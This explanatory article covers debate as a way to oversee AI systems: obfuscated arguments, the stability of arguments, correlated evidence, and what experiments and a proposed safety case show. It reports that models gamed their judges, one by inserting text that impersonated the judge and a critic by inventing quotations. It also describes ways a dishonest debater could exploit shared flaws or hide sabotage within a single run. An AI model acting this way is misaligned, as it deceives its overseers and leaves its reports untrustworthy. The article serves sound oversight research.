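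In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa, a commenter, asked for an example of a claim for which a stable argument might be difficult or impossible to find. Barnes replied that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that these requirements trade off against each other. She wrote that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. Irving added that Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims.

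The participants disagreed less about the theory than about how often the problem would arise. Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because the honest side usually has a compact and stable argument available. She thought exceptions to the latter, such as translation, were easy to find but might be relatively rare. Second, she suggested that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

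Her second hope is for a protocol that can recognise when debaters would know where to look for a flaw. High-level mathematical concepts let debaters judge quickly whether a proposed step is right in the primality test, but debaters have no such guide for the list of intervals that supposedly contain no factor. A protocol that could distinguish these cases could accept some long, unstable arguments that prover–estimator debate has to reject. Irving wrote that he agreed with her assessment.

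Pfau was more impressed by the new protocol, because it shows that a protocol can stop a dishonest debater from winning with obfuscated arguments. Barnes replied that she had never doubted this, since a judge can always stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

Pfau agreed that researchers should study how often stable arguments exist. He thinks language models already carry over much of what they learn from checkable tasks to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next, so the practical value of debate depends on how efficiently it can make those answers more reliable. To find out how often stable arguments exist for such questions, he proposed a dataset of textbook proofs in which debaters argue over whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't.

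Checking the mathematics doesn't settle this question, because a dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof of X that doesn't use Y. The honest debater has to argue that the proof with Y is more natural, or clearer for the book's readers. Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

Pfau, Barnes and Kwa were discussing the 2025 definition of stability, which tolerated only nearly independent errors. The July 2026 definition makes Pfau's example easier in one respect. Suppose Alice offers five clues, such as that the book proves Y in the preceding chapter and that the usual alternative needs methods the book never introduces. If all five are true and a majority is enough, ρ is 5/3, or about 1.7, even if the clues tend to be right or wrong together. But the judge must still be able to settle whichever clue the debate ends on. The judge can look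 up what is in the preceding chapter, but lacks the experience to decide which of two proofs is more natural.

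## Can an unstable argument be made stable or defended another way?

Prover–estimator debate gives Alice almost no reward for a correct argument in which every step is essential. Many good arguments have this form, so researchers have looked for ways to make them more stable before a debate begins or to recognise them as honest during the debate.

### Voting over independent evidence

In the first version of their paper on prover–estimator debate (June 2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues strengthened arguments with a method John von Neumann described in 1956 for building a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. Von Neumann's machine carries out each operation on several separate components and takes a majority vote before moving on. Similarly, Alice backs up each step of her argument with several pieces of evidence, and the step counts as true if most of them hold up.

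Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each piece of evidence fails 10 per cent of the time. The middle column of the table shows how often the conclusion fails if the pieces fail independently.

| Pieces of evidence per step | Conclusion fails, independent errors | ρ under the July 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 100 |
| 3 | 94% | 150 |
| 5 | 58% | 167 |
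| 9 | 8.5% | 180 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 188 |

With one piece of evidence per step, the argument is worthless. With 15, it almost always holds.

The 2025 paper calls a problem s-supported if every basic judgement in the argument has s pieces of evidence behind it, and each piece is almost certain to indicate the correct judgement whatever the others show. By Theorem 8.3, an s-supported problem with large enough s has a version with a stable decomposition. The proof alternates layers of the original argument with layers of voting.

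The construction requires a lot of evidence. If a proof takes 512,000 steps to check, Bob can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points on each piece of evidence, and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, then each vote needs about 33 pieces. The construction has two layers of voting, and each layer needs fresh copies of everything below it, so every basic judgement needs 33², or about 1,100, pieces. Each piece can point the wrong way in at most about one in 20 million cases. Evidence this reliable hardly needs a vote to correct its own errors, so the vote's purpose is to compensate for Bob's doubts.

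The July 2026 version of the paper omits the s-supported condition and Theorem 8.3, perhaps because of the result in the last column of the table. The corrected definition of stability allows errors to coincide, and voting then makes a conjunction slightly less stable. With nine pieces of evidence per step, Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that five of the pieces for some unknown step have failed. His error on each piece is then only 1/180, compared with 1/100 if each step had a single piece.

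A developer who wants the benefit of voting has to show that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can do this. They ask, for example, whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately tell whether one might be wrong without the others being wrong too.

### What correlation does to a vote

In August 2026, the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* analyzed what happens to the 2025 construction when independence fails. Its author was new to debate research and had not had the result checked, but the result follows from standard probability.

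Suppose Alice offers k pieces of evidence. Each is wrong with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation φ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the share of wrong pieces measures how much that share fluctuates from case to case. It has k terms of size p(1 − p), one for each piece, and k(k − 1) terms of size φp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair, all divided by k². This gives

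variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For m independent pieces, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent pieces that the correlated ones are worth:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, m approaches 1/φ. With a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

| Pieces of evidence | Worth in independent pieces, φ = 0.01 |
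|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 |

Even this may be too generous. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which applies the same formula to panels of AI judges, notes that the formula describes the effect of averaging errors, not the chance that a majority is wrong. If each piece is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 100 independent pieces would produce a wrong majority less than once in 10²³ cases, but an unlimited number of pieces with a correlation of 0.01 can produce one in about 0.56 per cent of cases.

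That figure comes from Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on how often a quantity can stray far from its average. The average share of wrong pieces is p, and a wrong majority requires a share of at least one half. For a very large number of similar pieces, the variance of the share is v = φp(1 − p), or 0.0009 here, and the chance of a wrong majority is at most

v / (v + (½ − p)²) = 0.0009 / 0.1609 ≈ 0.0056.

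In the worst case, about one debate in 180 has a hidden flaw that makes every piece of evidence slightly more likely to be wrong than right, while the evidence in all the other debates is as reliable as it appears.

The post's main example is more extreme. All the pieces of evidence rely on the same assumption, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and they all fail when it is wrong. The majority therefore fails 10 per cent of the time, whether Alice offers three pieces or three million. A judge who checks one piece in each of many debates finds a 10 per cent error rate, the same as with independent evidence. The shared failure shows up only when someone compares several pieces from the same debate.

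This suggests a partial defence. A developer could collect past debates whose right answers are now known, estimate the correlation, and distrust any vote for which Cantelli's limit is too high. But small correlations are hard to measure. For a single pair of sources, distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero with reasonable confidence takes about 40,000 settled cases. According to the post, a patient debater could also build up a clean record before exploiting a shared flaw. The overall correlation may also look harmless if judges fail together only on a small, vulnerable subgroup of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes such judges from those that fail together on all kinds of cases.

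### How often language models make the same mistakes

Independence is especially doubtful when AI systems supply or assess the evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, substantially more so when the models share a developer or architecture. The correlation is also higher between more accurate models, so better models may not provide more independent opinions.

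*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 1.3. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so even a large crowd is equivalent to only about three to ten independent forecasters.

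Panels of AI judges show the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The researchers counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. By this measure, the nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting couldn't identify which one.

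These studies concern models that all answer the same question. Alice might offer more varied evidence, such as a laboratory test, an archived letter and a clinical trial, which are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. But if one AI system found, summarised and vouched for all of it, that system's mistakes can affect every piece.

### Why false independence is a safety problem

A lack of stability makes debate less useful but doesn't help a dishonest Alice. A mistaken belief in independence does help her, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 version, because voting changes the question under debate.

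Suppose a developer wants to know whether a program works. With voting, the debaters argue about whether most of 20 tests indicate that it does. If the tests give wrong results independently of each other, the majority result almost always matches whether the program works. But if all 20 ran on a computer with an outdated library, the program may fail even though every test passed.

In that case, the debate correctly establishes that the tests passed, but not whether the program will work. Alice says yes and earns the full reward for an honest prover. A Bob who rightly thinks the program will fail has to give the tests low probabilities, and he loses when a person confirms that they passed. Further training makes both debaters more certain of the wrong answer. The developer should be able to detect trouble from Alice's average payoff, but here that payoff is high.

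Alice also chooses the evidence. If she gets more reward when a vote goes her way, training may teach her to prefer sources that share a flaw that helps her, even if she never intends to deceive anyone. The protocol does not check that the sources are independent, so the developer has to establish this some other way.

### Encoding a proof so that errors spread

Computer scientists can make a written proof robust without new evidence. Under the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, from the early 1990s, anyone with an ordinary proof can rewrite it in a longer form that needs only spot checks. A checker who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time.

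The rewriting spreads every error across the whole text. For example, a table with two entries, 3 and 5, can be represented by the line 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. Alice writes down the line's value at every x from 0 to 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. If she wants to change the second entry to 6, she needs the line 3 + 3x, which has the same value as the old one only at x = 0, so lying about one entry changes 100 of the 101 values.

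Longer tables need more variables. For a table with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, there is a unique polynomial in 20 variables that is linear in each variable and matches every entry, called the table's multilinear extension. If Alice uses remainders after division by a prime near a billion, the extensions of two different tables agree on at most about 20 in every billion points. A single wrong entry therefore changes the extension's value at almost every point. Alice might also write down values that fit no polynomial, so practical schemes include a test for that.

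This appears to eliminate instability. A false table differs from the true one at nearly every point, so Bob could no longer deny a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim.

The method fails when the proof depends on human judgement. To check a logical step at an arbitrary point, the checker replaces "x and y" with the product xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right answers when x and y are 0 or 1, and they also have a value when x is 57. A person's judgement has no such formula. Suppose a person judges whether a study has a clear flaw, and the studies are numbered in binary, so that study 12 is 1100. The encoding also requires an answer when the four digits are replaced by 57, 3, 88 and 41, but no study has that number. Alice can make up a value, but nobody can check it by asking a person.

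A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. The PCP theorem doesn't relativise, and neither does the theorem that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The 2018 debate theorem does relativise, because the two debaters take turns making moves and the judge consults the oracle only about ordinary questions at the end.

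Chen and colleagues found two exceptions for single provers. One covers computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this natural for human judgement, since a result that a few human errors could overturn would not mean much. But such computations are already stable, so the exception doesn't help with unstable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if changing a fraction ε of the answers never affects the result, ρ is at most about 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5 per cent.

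The other exception covers oracles whose answers come from a low-degree polynomial. For these oracles, a question about study 57, 3, 88, 41 would have a meaningful answer. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this kind of structure.

Even when every step has a formula, Alice must be able to compute the encoding, whose value at a typical point is a weighted sum of all the entries in the table. She can compute that sum for a million entries, but she could also write out the whole argument and use doubly-efficient debate. She can do neither with 10¹⁸ entries, so the encoded argument fails the A-provability condition, as Irving pointed out.

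### Machine-checked proof for the mathematical steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove all their mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that software can check every step. They would then debate only the claims that need judgement.

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that calculates drug doses. Alice's case has two parts, and both must hold. The first is a 100-step mathematical proof that the dose never exceeds a certain limit. The second is that most of nine clinical trials found this limit safe, and six did. Bob can defeat the case by overturning any one step of the proof or any two of the favourable trials, so ρ is 100 + 3 = 103. In a debate with one split, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/103², or about 0.0001.

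If Lean has checked the proof, Bob gains nothing by doubting its steps. That leaves one subclaim about the proof to debate, whether the theorem matches what the hospital needs, so ρ falls to 1 + 3 = 4 and the guarantee rises to 1/16, or about 0.06.

By late 2026 this division of labour was realistic for much of mathematics, since AI systems had proved 40 of Browning and colleagues' 50 statements in Lean. But it doesn't help Alice if she knows a good informal argument for one of the other ten and can't turn it into Lean.

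Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the right one. A programmer might ask for a function that sorts patients by urgency, and Alice might prove that its output is always in the right order. A function that always returns an empty list also satisfies this theorem. To exclude it, the theorem must also require that every patient on the original list appears in the output.

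Mathematicians make such mistakes in their own field, and seven of the 50 theorems were missing assumptions. Software can show that a statement is false, but someone still has to decide which assumption the mathematicians had in mind. A formal version may also leave out part of the informal one. For example, the Lean proof of the theorem on uncertain judgements in doubly-efficient debate counts only oracle queries as running time. Someone who heard only that "Lean has checked the theorem" would not know this.

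Checking the meaning of a statement is usually much easier than checking its proof, but it can be delicate too. If a theorem relies on 30 specially written definitions, the claim that it has the intended meaning is a conjunction with a ρ of 30, because every definition must be right.

Lean has also been useful in debate research. In the acknowledgements of the prover–estimator debate paper, the researchers thank Lean for "refusing to buy the second author's incomplete understandings" of the proof. But the main theorem in the first version was wrong, so Lean can't have checked that theorem as printed.

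The proposal depends on the hope, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call optimistic, that all relevant claims are either precise, like mathematical proofs, or tolerant of error, like conclusions from many noisy experiments. A long contract is neither, because one bad clause can ruin it and whether a clause is bad is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of any argument that relies on uncertain judgements and is this sensitive to each one. This is good advice for someone deciding what to believe, but a company that needs a sound contract can't switch to a question that is less sensitive to single errors.

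### Questions with a hidden answer

All the methods so far change Alice's argument. The protocol could instead leave a delicate argument as it is and test whether Alice understands it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed such a test in 2024. In the RSA example, Bob can't factor Alice's number, but he can make a similar one by multiplying two large primes. He then asks a fresh copy of Alice about it. With small primes, he might multiply 83 by 97 and ask whether the product, 8,051, has a factor between 80 and 90. If the copy says no, he reveals 83 and wins. An Alice who could answer such questions would pass.

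The secret that lets Bob answer his own question is called a trapdoor. In the proposed protocol, he has two options after Alice presents her argument:

- He can pick a step of her argument that he thinks is wrong, as in ordinary recursive debate.
- He can put a trapdoor question to a fresh copy of her. If the copy commits to an answer, he may continue the debate on that question. If it says it doesn't know, he has to go back to her original argument and pick a step.

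The method works only if Bob can produce trapdoor questions with little computation and Alice can't distinguish them from the questions that arise in her own argument. If his primes were unusual, she could spot his question, truthfully say that she doesn't know the answer, and keep lying about the original number.

One commenter asked why Alice wouldn't always say that she doesn't know. Someone suggested in reply that if she kept failing on similar questions, this should count as evidence that she couldn't answer the original one either. For this to work, the protocol would need a way to establish that two questions are equally hard. They conceded that no one knew how to formalise this usefully.

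For some problems, Bob can't make trapdoor questions. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Given a text x, the task is to find a second text w such that the hash of the two together has a required form, such as 40 zeros at the start. The only known approach is to keep trying, which takes about 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, attempts. Making up the question himself doesn't help Bob, because finding any pair of texts that works also takes about a trillion attempts.

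The task becomes suitable if the question gives both x and a target y, and asks for a w that makes the hash equal y. Bob then picks x and w at random, hashes them once and uses the result as y. Without w, Alice can't tell his target from a random one.

The difference seems to be that Bob can choose the output, as he can in several other problems. For instance, he can create a hard puzzle about friendship networks by generating a random network, secretly choosing a group of people, and adding links so that they all know one another.

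Turning this into a general rule is difficult. One idea was to require that whenever a kind of question can come up in a debate, its opposite can too. Bob would then choose a question and a possible solution at random, and if the solution failed, he would reverse the question's condition so that it worked. But reversing a condition can turn an easy problem into a very hard one. Computers can quickly find out whether a map has a route between two places that is no longer than a given length. The reversed question is whether the map has a route longer than that which never visits the same place twice. This is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An honest Alice who can answer the first question would lose the debate because she can't answer the second.

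In 2024 the researchers did not know which problems their method could handle. They said in the comments that they had found a different protocol with better properties and would publish it soon.

### Knowing which branch to search

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes proposed a more general test, which is whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument to search for a flaw. If they would, the judge could trust the argument even if it were long and unstable.

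She did not explain how a protocol would find this out. A developer could change one step of an argument without saying which, then ask fresh copies of the debaters which branch is now wrong. This would work well for the primality test. If the developer changed one of its 2,000 squarings, a debater could repeat the calculation and find the first number that differs. With the list of intervals, the developer could secretly replace the prime with the product of two large primes, and debaters would miss the error because every interval would still look free of factors. The developer would then know that the debaters' failure to find an error in the intervals is weak evidence that there is none.

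The debaters would have to be very reliable. In a tree with ten levels of two-way splits, a debater who picks the faulty branch 95 per cent of the time at each split reaches the faulty leaf in only 60 per cent of debates. One who picks it 99 per cent of the time gets there in 90 per cent. Planted errors might also be easier to find than real ones. Bob has the same difficulty in disguising his trapdoor questions.

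Barnes notes that even a successful test would not cover everything an AI system knows, because a system may know things for which there is no argument people could understand. She also thinks it plausible that her method for obfuscating any false claim fails if the debaters' knowledge has a little structure. One commenter on the 2024 post suggested looking for such structure by trying to build an obfuscated argument about the primality test and seeing what makes it difficult.

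Barnes called the title of the 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". Pfau expected the protocol to change the minds of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because they had probably not realised that such arguments threaten only completeness. Barnes had always seen the problem that way, and she replied that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples.

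Their views are compatible. The protocol prevents a dishonest Alice from benefiting from her list of intervals, which earlier recursive debate could not do, but it also rejects honest arguments that look the same.

### Is stability necessary?

Nobody has proved that debate needs stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the question as an open problem. Doubly-efficient debate works without stability when human answers are reliable and Alice can write out the whole argument.

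The closest result to a proof of necessity is a lower bound by Li and colleagues. They proved that protocols need at least about ρᵈ queries if they treat human judgement as a black box, where the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. The bound holds for each individual claim, not just the hardest ones. For a conjunction of a million steps, ρᵈ is a million. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob makes about that many queries himself when he predicts the human answer to each step.

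Debaters therefore cannot use protocols of this kind to defend an unstable argument that is too long for Bob to check. But real human judgements are related to one another. Someone who has seen a reviewer assess 50 studies can often guess what the reviewer will think of the next one. Li and colleagues conclude that extending debate to more problems requires giving up the black-box assumption. Chen and colleagues' result on low-degree oracles proves that additional structure can help. It is unknown whether human judgement has any structure that a debate protocol could use.

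## What have experiments shown, and what would a developer have to show?

Most experiments with debating language models use a much simpler game than the theorems describe. One model answers a question, another argues against the answer, and a judge decides after a few short messages. Nobody splits the claim into subclaims, so stability and obfuscation cannot affect the outcome as they do in the theory.

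### Debates with a single critic

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. In the baseline, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, and accuracy didn't improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

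People were still wrong about two times in five after the debate, compared with half the time for a coin toss. In the theorems, people have the easier task of settling only one small subclaim, so this error rate doesn't measure how reliable they would be at that task.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on a judge's verdicts, a setup closer to the original proposal. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The baseline had no critic. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

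| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after one critique by Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The larger benefit came later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). 30 per cent of the way through training, she was inserting text that impersonated the judge in about 90 per cent of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

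Bob's own behaviour was less encouraging. He won almost every debate by being verbose unless the researchers limited the length of his critiques. Even with a 100-word limit, he quibbled over the wording of problems, and with a deliberately weakened judge he made up quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reply that Bob's lies are acceptable as long as he makes Alice accurate, because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer. But they worry that the word limit also keeps him from explaining subtle errors.

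Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a Qwen3 model and easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A critic who speaks last can also hold back an objection until Alice can no longer answer it. A forum post of May 2026, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, proposes banning new arguments from final speeches and letting the side defending the claim speak last, both rules from American school debating. The post reports no experiment. In the comments, the debate researcher Ethan Elasky recalls an idea from the 2019 work at OpenAI, in which a debater could give up some reward in exchange for another round.

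It is unclear whether Bob has to be trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many answers and favouring the ones the judge scored highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 programming problems, Lean proofs and visual puzzles, mainly with Qwen3.6 as the judge. On the programming problems and proofs, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made accuracy worse, and adding a critic reduced the damage. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave no improvement over the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too mild, for a stronger critic to matter. Whether Bob needs training matters for prover–estimator debate because the proof constructs Bob in response to a particular Alice.

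In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics. They found that debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

In earlier studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a long text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage and found no consistent improvement over judges who answered alone. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, showed that training the debaters could make the judge more accurate.

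### Prover–estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment as the first to implement prover–estimator debate with trained language models. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later of models with three and eight billion. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading test. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge.

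Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60 per cent, and his errors fluctuated about as widely at the end of training as at the start. Alice's average reward was negative or close to zero, and she behaved much as the original model did. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent, although he could read the passage.

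Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's payoffs don't translate into something standard training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. An Alice who can't write relevant subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so training her doesn't test the theorem's incentives. They also kept the debates shallow to save computation, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

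Guan and Hou also changed Bob's objective. The protocol gives Bob the opposite of Alice's payoff, but they trained him to minimise the squared error of his probabilities, using answers from the stronger models as labels. This is a sensible way to teach him calibration, but a developer wouldn't have such labels for claims too large for anyone to judge. They did follow the advice to update Bob more often than Alice, with five updates for each of hers.

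The experiment included recursion but no obfuscated arguments, and it didn't compare stable arguments with unstable ones. It showed that these small models couldn't play the game, but not what more capable models would do.

### Why these tests could miss the problem

An obfuscated argument has to be large enough to make its flaw hard to find. In a debate with 100-word turns, Bob can read everything Alice has written, and if he can't find the mistake, the judge may. Elasky similarly points out in the discussion of the May 2026 post that school debaters have to present their whole case in the opening speeches, whereas the theory is about arguments too large to write out.

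The judge may also know the answer already. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems itself, so when it rejects a false solution, it may have worked out the right answer without needing Bob to locate the error. Kenton and colleagues point out that their rules encourage this. The verdict depends on Alice's final answer, so a judge who sees a flaw in her reasoning still has to work out whether the answer is wrong. In reading tests, someone can settle a dispute by looking up the passage, but nobody can settle one about RSA-2048 that way.

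Success in these experiments means doing better than a baseline. A model that reaches 74.7 per cent accuracy still gets about one problem in four wrong, and the average doesn't show why. Bob may have missed the error, or he may have found it and failed to persuade the judge. The equilibrium theorem, by comparison, guarantees more than 95 per cent correct answers when ε is 1 per cent.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob the correct verdicts during training. He learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. This resembles the predicament of an honest debater who knows that an argument is false but can't show where. The cause may be different, though, as Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was stubborn or its feedback too noisy.

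### What a better test would look like

Barnes proposed asking whether debaters know which branch of an argument to search, and Pfau proposed disputes about textbook proofs that the judge can't see. Irving and Pfau also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which calls for experiments on whether obfuscated arguments and instability are obstacles in practice, and whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium. It notes that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and split claims very little, if at all.

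A developer could use the factoring example to test for obfuscation by multiplying two secret primes and having Alice claim that the product is prime. Bob can find a factor of a 12-digit product with a short program, but not of a 617-digit one. As the numbers grow, Alice should go from losing nearly every debate to winning nearly every one in ordinary recursive debate, while her average payoff in prover–estimator debate should stay close to zero. The developer should also include numbers that are prime, because otherwise a protocol that rejected every claim would pass.

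To test stability, a developer could take nine facts that Alice knows and change only the combining rule. The table shows what Alice should earn on average in a debate with one split and ρ set to 1.8, if Bob chooses his best lie.

| Claim | If Bob is honest | If Bob denies the claim | Bob's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the nine are true | 0.31 | 0.56 | Honesty |
| All nine are true | 0.31 | 0.11 | Denial |

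A trained Bob who accepts the majorities and denies the conjunctions would confirm that instability matters in practice. If he accepts both, he hasn't learned to exploit the instability, and the experiment is more informative about his training than about the protocol.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that future protocols should give the debaters unequal roles and have them state their uncertainty explicitly. Experiments with a single critic already use unequal roles, but their critics don't give probabilities. Guan and Hou recommend building up to the full game in stages. Researchers would first check that the judge's answers are consistent, then collect coherent subclaims, train Bob on those alone, and only later train both debaters together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last. Working in this order, researchers could at least tell which part had failed.

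### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They consider in detail the danger that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

In their scenario, the system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks, let it run for about 12 hours, receive a research paper and reset the data centre. Debate trains the system beforehand, and training continues while it is in use. The case for safety has four parts:

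1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better with another strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the system gives few wrong answers.
3. Its error rate stays low in use because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues can't check the system's answers against the truth, so they compare them with the answers of an imaginary procedure that expands every branch of the argument and asks a judge about every leaf. They have to show that debate reproduces the procedure's answers, apart from small errors, and that those errors don't make the answers false. Efficiency matters to the first claim and stability to the second.

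| What the developer must show | Evidence the sketch proposes | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters of feasible size exist | A proof | The proof was still to be published |
| Training can find them | Results on simple games with a short list of strategies | Debate isn't such a game |
| The debaters don't hold back good moves | Methods that predict what further exploration would gain | No reliable method |
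| Obfuscated arguments don't win | A proof | The proof was still to be published |
| Small errors leave the conclusion unchanged | None; the entry is blank | Everything |
| Human answers have little systematic error | Trial debates and questions with known answers | No agreed limit on the error |

The July 2026 theorems supply the two proofs for prover–estimator debate, under the conditions on stability and on Alice's knowledge. They don't show that training can find the debaters. Lechner and colleagues say that theorists have neglected this step and should put learning at the centre of work on scalable oversight. The protocol by Li and colleagues, which doesn't rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, would make it easier to argue that training can find the debaters.

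To fill the blank entry, a developer would have to sample questions from the system's actual work and calculate ρ for the arguments it gives. Buhl and colleagues write that instability wouldn't make the system unsafe, because the protocol returns no answer to unstable questions. The published protocol can't abstain, so a developer would need to add that option.

Buhl and colleagues also point out that prover–estimator debate has no cross-examination, so Alice could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice.

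The last part of the case is a calculation. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run and sabotage requires ten bad ones. At an error rate of 5 per cent, an average run would contain 50 bad actions, so the case fails. At 0.1 per cent it would contain one, and if errors were independent, ten or more would occur in only about one run in nine million. But a system that wanted to do harm could save its errors for a single run. Over 100 runs, an average of 0.1 per cent allows 100 bad actions, which could all fall in the same 12-hour run. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run.

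The sketch adds a stricter check for the finished paper, which has to pass several debates. If each debate independently missed a false paper 20 per cent of the time, five debates would all miss it in about one case in 3,000. But if the judge has a blind spot, all five will miss the false paper for the same reason. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated judgements by Qwen3 models on one test. With correlations that high, five verdicts provide little more evidence than one.

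Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong version of their argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly to this kind of safety case. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI safety cases are mostly written to justify a finished system.

### What Alice's payoff can reveal

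Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, since a good Bob will hold it below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she often answers wrongly. But measuring this average precisely can take millions of debates. Suppose payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the developer wants a standard error equal to 5 per cent of the guaranteed payoff. This takes about 180 debates with ρ = 1.5 and one split, but about 19 million with five levels of six-to-three majorities, where the guarantee is only 0.0014.

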